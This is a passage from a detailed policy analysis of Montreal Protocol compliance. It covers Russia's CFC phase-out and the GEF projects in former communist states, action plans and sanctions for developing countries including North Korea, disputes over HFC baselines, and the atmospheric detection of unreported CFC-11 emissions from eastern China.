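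Russia sent the information, and some of the countries named in it supplied clarifications. This gave the Committee a second account of the same trade, which it rarely had. UNEP's *Decision IX/31* of 1997 records that Russia had sold new and reclaimed substances to both developing and industrialised Parties in 1996. From July 1996 it had exported only to developing countries and members of the CIS.

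The Parties described these limits as consistent with their 1995 decision. The wording of that decision had left open whether Russia could keep selling directly to developing countries, and in practice it evidently could. The Parties also softened their language on aid. Although they expected Russia to be in breach again in 1997, they no longer called the money contingent, and they recommended that funders, particularly the GEF, continue to consider it "favourably".

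The export limits can explain little of the fall in Russia's own consumption, because every tonne that a Russian plant made but could not export counted as Russian consumption. The limits would have reduced consumption only if they had made the plants produce less, and the plants kept their customers in the CIS and the developing world. Russia lost its market in the other industrialised countries, but that market had already closed to most new CFCs in January 1996. The loss of sales of recycled CFCs was more serious, because importing countries do not have to count them as consumption.

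The limits may have done more to curb smuggling. Werksman cites an estimate by the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, that in 1994 illegal imports from Russia and Estonia into the European Union were as large as the Union's own legal production.

### Closing the plants

The GEF's main Russian projects helped factories stop using CFCs, but did not stop other factories from making them. Donors set up a separate programme, the Special Initiative, that paid Russian producers to shut down their CFC and halon production. The World Bank managed it. According to the GEF Evaluation Office, bilateral donors gave $18 million and the GEF $8.5 million, and the programme eliminated nearly 29,000 ODP-tonnes of yearly production capacity.

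The closures cost about 91 cents per kilogram of capacity, while the GEF's other Russian projects cost about $1.74 per kilogram of consumption phased out. These figures are not strictly comparable, since a plant may run well below capacity, but closures were plausibly cheaper because donors dealt with a few large producers instead of many users. In the Czech Republic, the GEF paid only $212,000 to phase out about 2,000 ODP-tonnes of CFCs. The Russian closures also affected other countries, including Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which had bought their supplies from Russia.

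One Russian producer received compensation for ending the production of 6,124 tonnes of CFCs. It told the evaluators that the payment was appropriate, but its running costs had gone up because the plant now made its chemicals in the wrong proportions.

In 1998 Russia promised to end its production and consumption of CFCs and halons by 1 June 2000. It was six months late with halons, almost seven years after the treaty's original deadline of January 1994. CFC production mostly stopped in 2000. Reported consumption fell to zero in 2001, five years after the treaty's deadline. Russia continued to use small amounts of CFCs in medical inhalers and the aerospace industry, under exemptions it had to request from the Parties each year.

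After the GEF project began, Russia's yearly consumption rose to as much as 25,584 ODP-tonnes, nearly double the 1996 figure. The evaluators attribute this to Russia producing and stockpiling CFCs and halons, both for its own use and for export. Much of the stockpiling probably happened in 1999 and 2000, since the evaluators link it to the economic recovery that began in 1999. Producers and their customers also had good reason to stock up before the plants closed. Stockpiled chemicals count as consumption when they are made, not when they are used, so the benefit to the atmosphere would have come later than the fall in the official consumption figures.

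### The other transition countries

The GEF paid for ozone projects in 18 "countries with economies in transition", the treaty's term for the formerly communist states. The Parties adopted 38 compliance decisions on 15 of them. Many countries missed dates and quantities they had agreed to, but the GEF Evaluation Office reports that the Parties never applied sanctions to any of them. (It evidently does not count the 1995 limits on Russian exports.)

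The GEF required each of them to ratify the London Amendment first. The dates for Russia's neighbours and the amounts that the GEF actually spent on them were as follows:

| | Joined the Protocol | Ratified the London Amendment | GEF spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | October 1988 | June 1996 | 6.8 |
| Ukraine | September 1988 | February 1997 | 21.2 |
| Bulgaria | November 1990 | April 1999 | 9.6 |
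| Poland | July 1990 | October 1996 | 5.9 |
| Lithuania | January 1995 | February 1998 | 4.7 |
| Latvia | April 1995 | November 1998 | 1.3 |
| Estonia | October 1996 | April 1999 | 0.8 |
| Azerbaijan | June 1996 | June 1996 | 7.0 |
| Kazakhstan | August 1998 | July 2001 | 5.4 |
| Uzbekistan | May 1993 | June 1998 | 3.2 |
| Tajikistan | January 1998 | January 1998 | 0.8 |
| Turkmenistan | November 1993 | March 1994 | 0.4 |

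The GEF's rule may well have prompted some of the ratifications. But the GEF cannot have applied it strictly, since Kazakhstan's project began in 2000, before the country ratified in July 2001.

Estonia, Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan and Tajikistan all joined the Protocol after the 1996 deadline had passed, so they could hardly avoid a breach unless they had already stopped importing CFCs. This also makes it hard to say how late they were. The evaluators measure Kazakhstan against a deadline of January 1996, for example, although it had no duties under the Protocol until it joined in 1998.

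**Ukraine** was the largest case after Russia. It consumed 1,402 ODP-tonnes of CFCs and 64 of halons in 1996. It also made carbon tetrachloride, and production reached 2,820 ODP-tonnes in 1998. Ukraine asked to go on importing CFCs until 2010 to service refrigerators, but the Parties refused. It then promised to end its consumption by 2002, about six years after the treaty's deadline, and did so except for CFCs in medical inhalers, which the Parties allowed it to import until 2005. The GEF spent $9.8 million to eliminate about 500 ODP-tonnes a year at the refrigerator maker NORD, and about $3.1 million to eliminate a similar quantity at an aerosol company.

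**Belarus** had committed to ending consumption by 1 January 2000. Its refrigerator company Atlant expanded after receiving GEF money. Yet Belarus remained a source of compressors designed for CFCs. In Russia, fitting one of these to an old refrigerator cost about half as much as buying a new refrigerator, which kept up the demand for CFCs there.

Bulgaria and Poland had also feared that they would miss the deadline, but Victor reports that both complied. Local co-financing in Poland came to $13.5 million, more than twice what the GEF spent there. In Ukraine, the project's planners had counted on $36.9 million of co-financing but got only $4 million.

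Latvia's consumption of ozone-depleting substances rose after its project began, because it imported more. The Lithuanian refrigerator maker Snaigė used its grant to gain market share. UN agencies ran the GEF projects in the Baltic states, the Caucasus and Central Asia, and these countries took an average of 4.9 years to go from receiving their first GEF money to reporting zero consumption. The countries where the World Bank ran the projects, which were mostly larger and further west, took an average of 3.3 years.

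Armenia and Turkmenistan were two slow cases that raise the UN agencies' average. Both asked to be reclassified as developing countries, and the Parties agreed, which moved their final deadline to 2010. Russia had wanted similar treatment in 1995 but did not get it. The Parties were more generous to countries that consumed little and did not supply others.

**Uzbekistan** consumed 260 ODP-tonnes of CFCs in 1996. In 1998 it agreed to regulate imports and stop consumption by 2002, and it has reported zero consumption since then. Its only refrigerator factory received $1.5 million. UN officials had based the grant on an output of 250,000 refrigerators a year, but the factory has averaged 4,760 since 2003. Under the Multilateral Fund's rules it would have qualified for about a tenth of the money.

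**Kazakhstan** did less well. In 2001 it agreed to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals in stages, ending with CFCs and the fumigant methyl bromide in 2004. It met the deadlines for halons and solvents but was a year late with CFCs. In 2005 the Parties noted this "with concern", along with its failure to ban imports of equipment that used the chemicals, and asked for a full national plan. The GEF project achieved 83 per cent of its target. Several foam makers had promised to use only substances harmless to ozone but later switched to HCFCs because they insulated better.

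### How much the projects achieved

The GEF Evaluation Office carried out its study in 2008 and 2009 with Touchdown Consulting, a Brussels firm. The team first worked out how each project was supposed to lead to lower consumption. It then tested this account with detailed case studies in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, shorter field visits in ten other countries, and desk reviews of the remaining four. It also compared consumption before and after the projects.

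The evaluators had wanted a control group of similar countries without aid, ideally outside the Protocol, but there was none because almost every country had joined. They filled gaps in the data by interpolation and limited most of the statistics to CFCs and halons. They could not include other possible causes, such as chemical prices or the quality of government, and warned that this might bias the results.

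The evaluators' regional totals suggest that aid played only a modest role. The 18 countries consumed about 304,000 ODP-tonnes in 1986, about 21,000 in 1996 and 1,665 in 2007. About 94 per cent of the fall had therefore happened by 1996. The evaluators attribute much of the early decline to poor economic conditions after the end of communism. They credit the GEF with helping to eliminate about 19,260 ODP-tonnes a year, nearly all of what remained.

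The GEF's totals overstate the reductions its money paid for. Some firms in Russia and Ukraine failed the World Bank's test of financial health, and others refused to take it or never applied. Many of them later replaced their equipment at their own expense, but the GEF's totals still include them. In some cases, GEF money had covered only 30 per cent of the reduction it counted.

The evaluators' main argument is that the projects prevented consumption from rising again when the economies recovered. They tested this with a correlation coefficient, which is close to 1 when two quantities rise and fall together and close to −1 when one rises as the other falls. The two quantities here are national output and the consumption of ozone-depleting substances:

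| | Before the project | After it began | Years in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0.98 | −0.68 | 1997–2000 |
| Ukraine | 0.77 | −0.85 | 1998–2004 |
| Kazakhstan | 0.49 | −0.92 | 2001–2004 |
| Uzbekistan | 0.79 | −0.94 | 1998–2001 |

The signs of the coefficients change as the evaluators expected, but the test is weak. Three of the four later periods each contain only four yearly figures, so a coefficient would have to be above about 0.95 or below about -0.95 to be statistically significant by the usual test. Only Ukraine's coefficient, which is based on seven yearly figures, would pass the threshold for its sample size.

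The Russian result is particularly doubtful. The second period ends in 2000, so it leaves out the drop to zero in 2001. A negative coefficient could also mean that consumption rose while output fell, and the evaluators say Russian consumption rose after the project started. In Uzbekistan, consumption was already falling from 1993, five years before the project, while output grew. The evaluators attribute this to the government's own import rules.

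The interviews provide better evidence. In the survey, 32 of 33 foam, aerosol and solvent companies had reached their phase-out targets. Across all sectors, 54 of the 71 companies were still in business in 2009. Some said the money had helped them convert quickly and made them more profitable, but their accounts may be biased because companies received new equipment for free or nearly so.

Of the 18 countries, the nine that later joined the European Union did best. They usually passed laws on ozone-depleting substances before their projects began or soon afterwards, and kept updating them. The evaluators attribute much of this to accession, since new members had to make their laws meet the Union's stricter rules. Membership was worth far more to a candidate than a few million dollars of GEF money. However, the study cannot separate the effect of accession from that of GEF funding, because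 all nine countries had both.

### Slump, money and export limits

The slump explains most of the fall in Russia's consumption up to 1996, but not why consumption reached zero. The economy was growing by 1999, and the rise to 25,584 ODP-tonnes shows that Russian plants could still supply much larger quantities. After the plants closed, consumption stayed close to zero even as the economy kept growing.

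The closures are therefore the best explanation for the end of Russia's non-compliance. They are also the strongest evidence that the funding helped, since donors paid producers directly to shut down. Russia's own laws mattered too. Between 1995 and 2001 the government introduced trade licences, production limits, and then a production ban with some exemptions. Nobody knows whether it would have enforced the ban without the payments.

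The grants to companies that used CFCs are harder to assess. The Protocol's expert panel estimated in 1995 that the transition countries would need about $265 million from abroad, but the GEF eventually spent $138 million. In Russia it spent $45 million of an approved $76 million, partly because it cancelled some projects and exchange rates moved in its favour. The phase-out still went ahead, and many companies probably paid for their own conversion once the supply of new CFCs was ending. Victor likewise stresses that the GEF covered only part of the cost, and that compliance was expensive for Russia even with the grants.

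Some of the grants also paid for things that had little to do with CFCs. At Harmonia, an aerosol factory in Moscow, the GEF based its support on a capacity of 20 million cans a year, four or five times what the factory made. The grant also paid for new buildings, a road, an asphalt courtyard and four railway wagons.

By comparison, the export limits had a small effect. They may have made smuggling into Western markets harder, and the dispute over them gave the Committee a reason to demand detailed trade records. But Russia didn't stop producing CFCs until more than four years after the Parties imposed the limits, when donors were paying for the closures.

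### After the projects ended

Many of the gains outside the European Union depended on offices that the projects had paid for. Russia abolished its project unit in 2004 and no longer collected data systematically. When the evaluators visited Ukraine, all four posts in its ozone office were vacant, although the government filled them in 2009. Kazakhstan's office relied on outside contracts and grants. The GEF had approved more money for some of these offices in 2007, but two years later only one country had received any.

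Customs control was also weak. Russia had 690 border checkpoints, and most of its customs officers had no training in ozone-depleting substances and no equipment to detect them. Companies told the GEF Evaluation Office that CFCs were easy to buy in Russia, with labels suggesting they came from China. Kazakhstan had started importing methyl bromide again.

Halons had received even less attention. National experts thought that between 5,000 and 11,000 tonnes remained in Russian fire-fighting systems. The GEF had planned a programme to recover and store them, but dropped it because the proposed equipment purchase did not meet the World Bank's procurement rules. In Ukraine, halon still protected most of the pumping stations on the gas pipeline from Russia to Europe. Companies in several countries also kept old CFCs in drums that could leak, because they had nowhere to destroy them.

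Russia's next breach was exporting 70.2 tonnes of HCFCs in 2009 to an industrialised state that had joined neither the Copenhagen Amendment nor the Beijing Amendment. Russia had ratified both in December 2005. The Parties did not name the buyer in their decision, but Kazakhstan fits the description. Of the 17 transition countries whose ratifications the evaluators listed that year, only Kazakhstan had joined neither amendment.

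The quantity was small, less than 4 ODP-tonnes if it was all HCFC-22, and it became known because Russia reported it. UNEP records that the Parties decided in 2011 to take no further action, imposed no new export limits, and said only that they would monitor Russia's progress closely.

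## Plans of action for developing countries, from the 1999 freeze to HFCs

Before July 1999, developing (Article 5) countries could break the Protocol's reporting rules but not its limits on CFCs, which did not yet apply to them. The freeze that began that month put most of the treaty's members at risk of a breach. Of the first 185 Parties to report data for 2024, 135 were Article 5 countries, according to UNEP. The Ozone Secretariat's numbered list of Implementation Committee recommendations had passed 1,000 by the end of 2025. The number of breaches is much smaller, because one case can produce several recommendations and many recommendations concern late data or corrections.

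Russia and its neighbours had depended on the GEF for money, but developing (Article 5) countries draw on the treaty's own Multilateral Fund, and the Parties elect its Executive Committee. Officials from the Fund and the four agencies that run its projects attend the Implementation Committee's sessions, so members can ask them when a country's next project is due or whether its customs licensing works.

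The link between the Fund and the Committee could be closer. At the October–November 2025 session, one member observed that a country's difficulties often show up first in its reports to the Fund, and wondered whether the Fund could alert the Committee early. The legal experts who revised the procedure in 1998 had refused to let the Fund's secretariat bring cases.

### From a yearly report to a plan

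A recent case from Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a small Caribbean state, went through most of the stages. In February 2025 the country reported that in 2024 it had consumed HFCs equivalent to 45,975 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Its limit was 25,280 tonnes. On 25 July the Secretariat wrote to ask for an explanation. The country had three months to reply, and the Committee met six days after the deadline.

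The government blamed the pandemic and a volcanic eruption in 2021, which led to a burst of rebuilding and a growing demand for cooling. It also sent a plan of action to return to its limit no earlier than 2034. Many Committee members thought this too slow, and one proposed 2029. The Secretariat emailed the government during the session, and the government replied that much of the country's HFC equipment would stay in use until about 2035 and that a small island pays more per unit for new technology.

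A week later, the Parties found the country in breach, noted its "prolonged timeline" and asked for a new plan, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025). The country kept its aid and received the standard caution. The new plan was to follow its Kigali implementation plan, the national programme through which the Fund pays for HFC cuts. In June 2026, before that programme was ready, the government sent a revised plan of action with 2027 as the date for returning to compliance. UNEP records that the Committee accepted the revised plan in July and forwarded it to that year's Meeting of the Parties.

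A case can also end without a plan if the country's figures were wrong. Zambia first reported 1,166,837 tonnes of HFCs for 2024, against a limit of 699,513, and blamed the excess on a typing error. Its first correction still left it over the limit, and the Parties found it in breach in November 2025. In March 2026, Zambia reported that it had counted the chemicals in refrigerant mixtures twice, once as part of the mixtures and once separately. Removing the duplicates brought it within its limit. By July 2026, six countries flagged by the Secretariat had cleared themselves by correcting their data, and two more had done so by revising their baselines.

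When a country really has exceeded its limit, the time it takes to return to compliance varies widely. Israel, which is on the industrialised countries' timetable, consumed 4.33 ODP-tonnes of HCFCs in 2024 against a limit of 1.60. During the war that began in 2023, an emergency order had lifted its import limits for defence and medical uses. In 2025 its consumption fell to 0.47 ODP-tonnes. Libya submitted a plan in 2015 to return to within its HCFC limit by 2022. The Parties closed its case only in November 2025, after Libya had also banned imports of refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment containing HCFCs.

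### Bosnia and Herzegovina's plan of 2003

Bosnia and Herzegovina had a baseline of 24 ODP-tonnes of CFCs but consumed 176 in 2000 and 200 in 2001, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/21* of 2002. In that decision, the Parties found the country in breach and asked for a plan. One likely reason for the excess is that the baseline was the average for 1995–97. The Bosnian war ended only in December 1995, so the country's limit was low, probably because it reflected a ruined economy.

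Consumption reached 243.6 ODP-tonnes in 2002. A year later, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/30*, the Parties accepted a plan that set the yearly ceilings below. The treaty limits are calculated from the baseline and the CFC timetable for Article 5 countries.

| CFCs, in ODP-tonnes | Treaty limit | Ceiling in the plan | Excess that the plan tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 24 | 235.3 | 211.3 |
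| 2004 | 24 | 167 | 143 |
| 2005 | 12 | 102.1 | 90.1 |
| 2006 | 12 | 33 | 21 |
| 2007 | 3.6 | 3 | none |
| 2008 and 2009 | 3.6 | 0 | none |

The plan also covered methyl bromide. Consumption was to fall from 11.8 ODP-tonnes in 2002 to 5.61 in 2005 and 2006, and end by January 2007, except for any critical uses the Parties might authorise. Developing countries in general had until 2015 to end theirs.

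Bosnia also promised two legal steps. By 2004 it would set up a licensing system, with quotas, for imports and exports of ozone-depleting substances. Because the country imported all the ozone-depleting substances it consumed, a quota could in principle enforce each year's ceiling directly, provided customs officers could recognise the chemicals. By 2006 it would ban imports of equipment that used these substances. Without such a ban, every imported CFC refrigerator would create years of demand for servicing gas.

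Bosnia reported consuming 22.1 ODP-tonnes of CFCs in 2007 and 8.8 in 2008, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXI/18* of 2009. Both figures exceeded the plan's ceilings and the treaty limit of 3.6, although consumption had fallen by 96 per cent in six years. The Parties accepted a second plan, with a ceiling of zero for 2009 and 2010, and repeated their caution, but they did not suspend any trade. The licensing system was in place by then, since Bosnia now promised only to monitor it.

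Bosnia also breached its limit for the solvent methyl chloroform, consuming 3.6 ODP-tonnes in 2003 and 2.44 in 2004 against a baseline of 1.548. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVII/28* sets out a separate plan for the solvent. According to the Ozone Secretariat, Bosnia then exceeded its HCFC limit of 4.7 ODP-tonnes by 0.43 in 2013, which led to another plan. The Fund had approved $1.3 million for Bosnia by the time of the first decision, $3.4 million by 2009 and almost $6.3 million by May 2025.

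### Does a plan legalise delay?

Between 2003 and 2006, Bosnia's plan let it consume about 465 ODP-tonnes more than the treaty allowed, an excess of more than 19 times its baseline. The other Parties treated it like a member in good standing as long as it was making progress. A government that had cut its imports on time might reasonably have doubted that it gained anything by doing so.

In 2002 the Parties suggested quotas that would freeze imports at the baseline. The plan they accepted a year later started at almost ten times that level. Its first ceiling also required little change, since it was only 3 per cent below the previous year's consumption and the Parties adopted it in November 2003, when the year was nearly over.

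Bosnia's plan left the treaty limit in force, and the Parties still recorded a breach. Bosnia also took on yearly ceilings and laws that the treaty did not require. It could not realistically have cut its CFC consumption from 243.6 ODP-tonnes to 24 in a single year. The plan's end point was also stricter than the treaty, which let Article 5 countries use small amounts of CFCs until 2010.

This answers the charge of legalising a breach better than the charge of tolerating delay. How much delay the Parties tolerate depends on how hard the Committee bargains. The Committee was stricter with Saint Vincent than with Bosnia, and brought Saint Vincent's date for returning to compliance forward by at least seven years.

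Even so, the revised plan in effect asked permission for Saint Vincent to leave compliance for a year after it had already returned to it. The country had restricted imports in January 2025, and its consumption that year fell to 17,599 tonnes, well within the treaty limit. The cut left too little gas for servicing equipment, so the government raised its import quota again. The plan allows 36,002 tonnes in 2026, 42 per cent above the treaty limit.

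Around 2001 Nepal seized about 74 tonnes of CFCs that an importer had brought in without a licence, when its yearly limit was 27 ODP-tonnes. The Parties congratulated Nepal on the seizure but at first warned that selling any of the CFCs at home would put it in breach. In 2004 they let Nepal release the stock in yearly portions that stayed within each year's limit. Under the treaty's usual accounting rules, the whole shipment would have counted in the year it was imported. That would have punished Nepal for catching a smuggler and reporting it, and given other governments a reason not to report their own seizures.

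In Bangladesh, drug companies were still using CFCs as the propellant in asthma inhalers when the 85 per cent cut took effect in 2007, and the country exceeded its limit that year and the next. In 2009 the Parties accepted a plan to end its CFC consumption in 2010, except for essential uses, and then authorised CFCs for its inhalers. The exemption brought Bangladesh back within the rules before its companies had finished switching propellants. The Parties had refused Poland a similar exemption in 1995, but Poland wanted it for servicing refrigerators, which is harder to call essential than asthma medicine.

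### North Korea and the first suspension

North Korea had given way to a threat in 1998, when it only had to send figures, but its HCFC case was harder. In 2020 it submitted a plan to return to compliance by 2023 and warned that the plan depended on help from the Fund. The Committee's president repeated this warning to the Parties that year. But the agencies stopped their work in the country because of United Nations Security Council sanctions, and North Korea never received the help.

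North Korea kept to its plan in 2020 and 2022 and missed it in the other years, by very different margins:

| HCFCs, in ODP-tonnes | Production allowed | Production reported | Consumption allowed | Consumption reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.80 | 24.81 | 58.00 | 58.03 |
| 2023 | 0 | 24.77 | 33.20 | 57.76 |
| 2024 | 17.9 | 21.61 | 50.7 | 51.43 |

The excess in 2021 was trivial, and North Korean officials attributed it to a calculation error. The plan's limits for 2023 were much stricter than the treaty's, which were the same for 2023 as for 2024. Reported production and consumption had both fallen every year since 2020, but not nearly fast enough to meet the plan.

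The Parties cautioned North Korea in 2020, 2023 and 2024. A North Korean representative told the Committee in mid-2025 that his country had received no money or technology. The Committee asked for a written explanation of the excesses and a new plan by 15 September, and said it would otherwise recommend stronger measures. The Committee received neither, and in November the Parties suspended all trade in HCFCs between North Korea and the other Parties until it returned to compliance or they decided otherwise.

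UNEP describes the decision on North Korea as the first time the Parties applied item C of the indicative list. Werksman had read the 1995 limits on Russia's exports as an earlier use, but only the North Korea decision expressly cites the list.

The Committee seems to have used its strongest measure first against North Korea more because the country had failed to cooperate than because of the size of its breach. North Korea's consumption in 2024 was 1.4 per cent over the limit and its production 21 per cent over. Israel's HCFC consumption that year was 171 per cent over, but the Committee only asked it for a plan. Israel had reported itself, explained the cause and sent a representative when invited, while North Korea had ignored repeated requests over several years.

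The suspension may have little effect on North Korea's supply. No Party had reported exporting HCFCs to the country since 2021, and a few had reported small imports from it in 2025. Yet by its own figures, North Korea consumed 51.43 ODP-tonnes in 2024 and produced 21.61, so its imports must have exceeded its exports by 29.82 ODP-tonnes, or about 540 metric tonnes if it was all HCFC-22. Either exporters were not reporting these sales, or smugglers supplied the gas, or North Korea's figures are wrong. In the first two cases, the suspension would reduce the supply only if governments began to stop shipments that they had not reported before.

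North Korea called the suspension "wholly unacceptable" in December 2025, but during a meeting in Bangkok in July 2026, an official from its mission to Thailand met the Secretariat several times. He said his country could not comply while the sanctions blocked its aid. The Secretariat replied that it had no say over the sanctions but was willing to work on a new plan that took them into account.

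The Committee then asked the Secretariat to summarize what the sanctions forbid and to study whether an online workshop was feasible. If North Korea did not establish a reliable channel of communication within 60 days, the Secretariat was to consider asking a third party to help. UNEP said it could still offer information and other non-financial help, which North Korea had not requested.

The procedure is weakest in a case like this, because its combination of aid and threats assumes that aid is available. Here, one part of the United Nations was blocking the help that another part's treaty had promised. A suspension could not replace a factory's equipment, but it may still have brought North Korea into talks. The meetings in Bangkok were also partly due to chance, since North Korea had a mission in the city.

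### HFC limits and disputed baselines

HFCs have led to new non-compliance cases, many of them about statistics. After the 2024 freeze, most Article 5 countries must make their first cut, of 10 per cent, in 2029, according to Refindustry's *UNEP partners assess Kigali delivery ahead of 2029 HFC cut*. Almost all Parties have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), and worldwide HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023.

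The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in a briefing for the Fund's Executive Committee that 14 of 122 countries had exceeded their HFC consumption baselines in 2023 or 2024 (EIA, 2025). Eight of the 14 already had approved Kigali implementation plans, five had funding to prepare one, and one was in line for that funding. The 14 include Saint Lucia, for which the Parties had put off any finding of a breach because the pandemic had distorted its baseline.

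For these countries the baseline is their average HFC consumption in 2020–22 plus 65 per cent of their HCFC baseline. Guinea, which corrected both parts in 2025, makes a good example (in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent):

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average HFC consumption, 2020–22 | 1,343,328 | 1,779,953 |
| 65 per cent of the HCFC baseline | 483,647 | 19,000 |
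| HFC baseline | about 1,827,000 | about 1,799,000 |

Guinea's HFC figure went up by a third, but its HCFC figure had been far too high, so its limit fell slightly.

Data were hard to collect in the baseline years because the pandemic disrupted trade and many customs services could not yet identify HFCs. Mali did not require importers to have authorisation for them, and Morocco's customs codes grouped mixtures together. But governments also have an incentive to find errors, because every later cut is a percentage of the baseline. If a country's baseline is revised upwards, it can use more HFCs every year from then on.

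The Parties therefore require evidence, such as invoices, customs papers and survey reports, before they change a figure. In November 2025 they approved revisions for 11 countries. Nigeria's was by far the largest, doubling its recorded average HFC consumption for 2020–22 from about 9.5 million to 19.3 million tonnes. But some changes were not self-serving. Brazil lowered its 2022 figure by 12 per cent after finding that companies had never used some of their export licences. In 2026 Belize asked for a baseline two-thirds lower because it had used the wrong unit conversions.

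The longest dispute has been over Armenia's request to raise its baseline by 56 per cent, which the Committee discussed at five sessions in a row. Armenia belongs to the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union with Russia and others, and does not monitor trade with the other members. Armenia's representative estimated that 90 per cent of purchases had gone through two Russian online marketplaces. One could trace only 7 tonnes of deliveries between 2020 and 2025, and the other provided no data.

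Some Committee members thought that Armenia had done all it could. Others worried that if they accepted a survey in place of trade records, every member of a customs union would ask for the same treatment. The Committee put off the decision. The Fund will pay for an independent check of Armenia's figures, with results due in 2027, after which Armenia can renew its request. Until then the old baseline applies. Armenia had still not reported its 2024 data by July 2026, so nobody could tell whether it had exceeded that baseline.

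Mali's request will be harder to settle. Mali consumed 1,773,126 tonnes in 2024 against a limit of 399,935, and asked for its baseline to be raised by 273.5 per cent. It sent only signed declarations from importers, and told the Secretariat that invoices and customs records were unavailable because of the conflict in the country since 2012. The Committee asked for more evidence and gave it more time. Even with the baseline Mali wants, about 1,494,000 tonnes, it would still have been in breach in 2024.

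### The decisions of November 2025 and 2026

The Parties adopted all nine decisions that the Committee proposed in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 7 November 2025* (2025):

| Subject | Countries |
|---|---|
| Late data for 2024 | Armenia, Comoros, Iceland, Sao Tome and Principe |
| Revised baseline data | 11 countries, including Nigeria, Brazil and Guinea |
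| No report of a working HFC licensing system | Djibouti, San Marino |
| Completion of a plan | Libya |
| Suspension of HCFC trade | North Korea |
| HFC breaches (one decision each) | Mali, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tajikistan, Zambia |

By July 2026, three of the four countries that were late in reporting their data had sent it. Tajikistan, which is on the industrialised countries' timetable, had missed the March deadline for its plan. San Marino's licensing system was five years overdue. The country had not answered letters about it, although the official who received them sent in the country's data every year.

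The Committee sent three draft decisions from its July session to the next Meeting of the Parties, held in Kigali in November 2026. They covered the plans of Saint Vincent and Israel, and the lower baseline for Belize. Israel's plan was already largely out of date, because its main benchmark was a ceiling of 1.645 ODP-tonnes for 2025 and Israel had reported 0.47 for that year before the Committee met.

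The Kigali Meeting also decided how much money developing countries would get for 2027–29. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports. The Parties settled on $695 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Only $360 million is new money, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier years.

The package covers between 41 and 57 per cent of the estimated need, though the Secretariat calls the support adequate. Donors can also point to the leftover money, since the Fund had evidently not spent all that it received. But the first HFC cut for most developing countries falls in 2029, the last year of the period. Because the package is so far below the experts' estimate, more governments may be tempted to give notice under Article 5 that aid is inadequate, which would hold off the non-compliance procedure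 for a time.

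## Emissions that no country reported: CFC-11 and HFC-23, 2018 to 2026

The Implementation Committee works from countries' own figures, so it can miss production that a government hides or does not know about. In May 2018, scientists reported from their own air measurements that more CFC-11 was entering the atmosphere than the Parties' reports could explain. Factories had used CFC-11 mainly to blow insulating foam, and the last deadline for phasing out CFCs had passed in 2010.

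### A decline that slowed

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used measurements from remote sites run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. They expected some emissions because old foam and equipment still held about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 2008, which leaks out over decades. But with no new production, the leaks should shrink and the concentration in the air should fall faster.

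CFC-11 breaks down slowly in the stratosphere. Montzka and colleagues used an average lifetime of 57.5 years, which means that about 1.7 per cent of the gas disappears each year. From 2002 to 2012 the concentration fell by only 0.85 per cent a year, so emissions were replacing about half of the loss. By 2015–17 the yearly fall had slowed to about 0.4 per cent. Either emissions had risen or the way the atmosphere moves and destroys the gas had changed.

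A simple model of the atmosphere, with constant air circulation, gave these emissions:

| | CFC-11 emissions, tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| 2002–12 | 54,000 ± 3,000 |
| 2014–16 | 67,000 ± 3,000 |
| Increase | 13,000 ± 5,000 (25 ± 13 per cent) |

Countries had reported production close to zero since 2006.

Two other observations pointed to a new source in the northern hemisphere. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres grew by half, as expected if more gas were entering in the north, since it takes time to mix southwards. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, HCFC-22 and an industrial solvent, both of which eastern Asia emits in large amounts, had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009. CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012.

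The evidence that emissions had increased was stronger than the evidence for how much. When Montzka and colleagues ran more detailed simulations with real weather, changes in air circulation explained part of the slowdown, and the true increase could have been as little as half their first estimate. But none of the simulations with constant emissions reproduced the growing difference between the hemispheres.

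The researchers also considered innocent explanations. Demolishing old buildings releases CFC-11 from foam, but the resulting rise in emissions should have appeared first in the rich countries that used most of the chemical in the 1970s, and American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. If the reported production figures were right, the share of the old stock escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years. Accidental production in other chemical processes seemed too small. The remaining explanation was unreported new production, probably in eastern Asia.

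### From eastern Asia to Shandong and Hebei

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) sent investigators to China soon after the paper came out. Eighteen companies in ten provinces confirmed that they used CFC-11. According to the EIA's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*, illegal use was widespread among the country's foam makers. These admissions are good evidence that companies were using the gas, but they cannot show how much of the worldwide increase came from China.

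Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) made that estimate in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They used two stations much closer to the source, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the concentration jumps whenever polluted air blows over from the mainland. As Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains, the researchers used weather data to simulate how plumes travel, which let them trace the jumps back to the places that must have released the gas.

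Eastern China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the worldwide increase. The region was also emitting unusual amounts of CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*. Both gases can escape when a plant makes CFC-11, so companies had probably been making CFC-11 there as well as using it.

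Nobody has traced the rest of the increase. It may also have come from China, or from one of the many regions with no station near enough to detect it. An article in The Conversation (2019) noted these gaps in monitoring and reported that Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal production plants.

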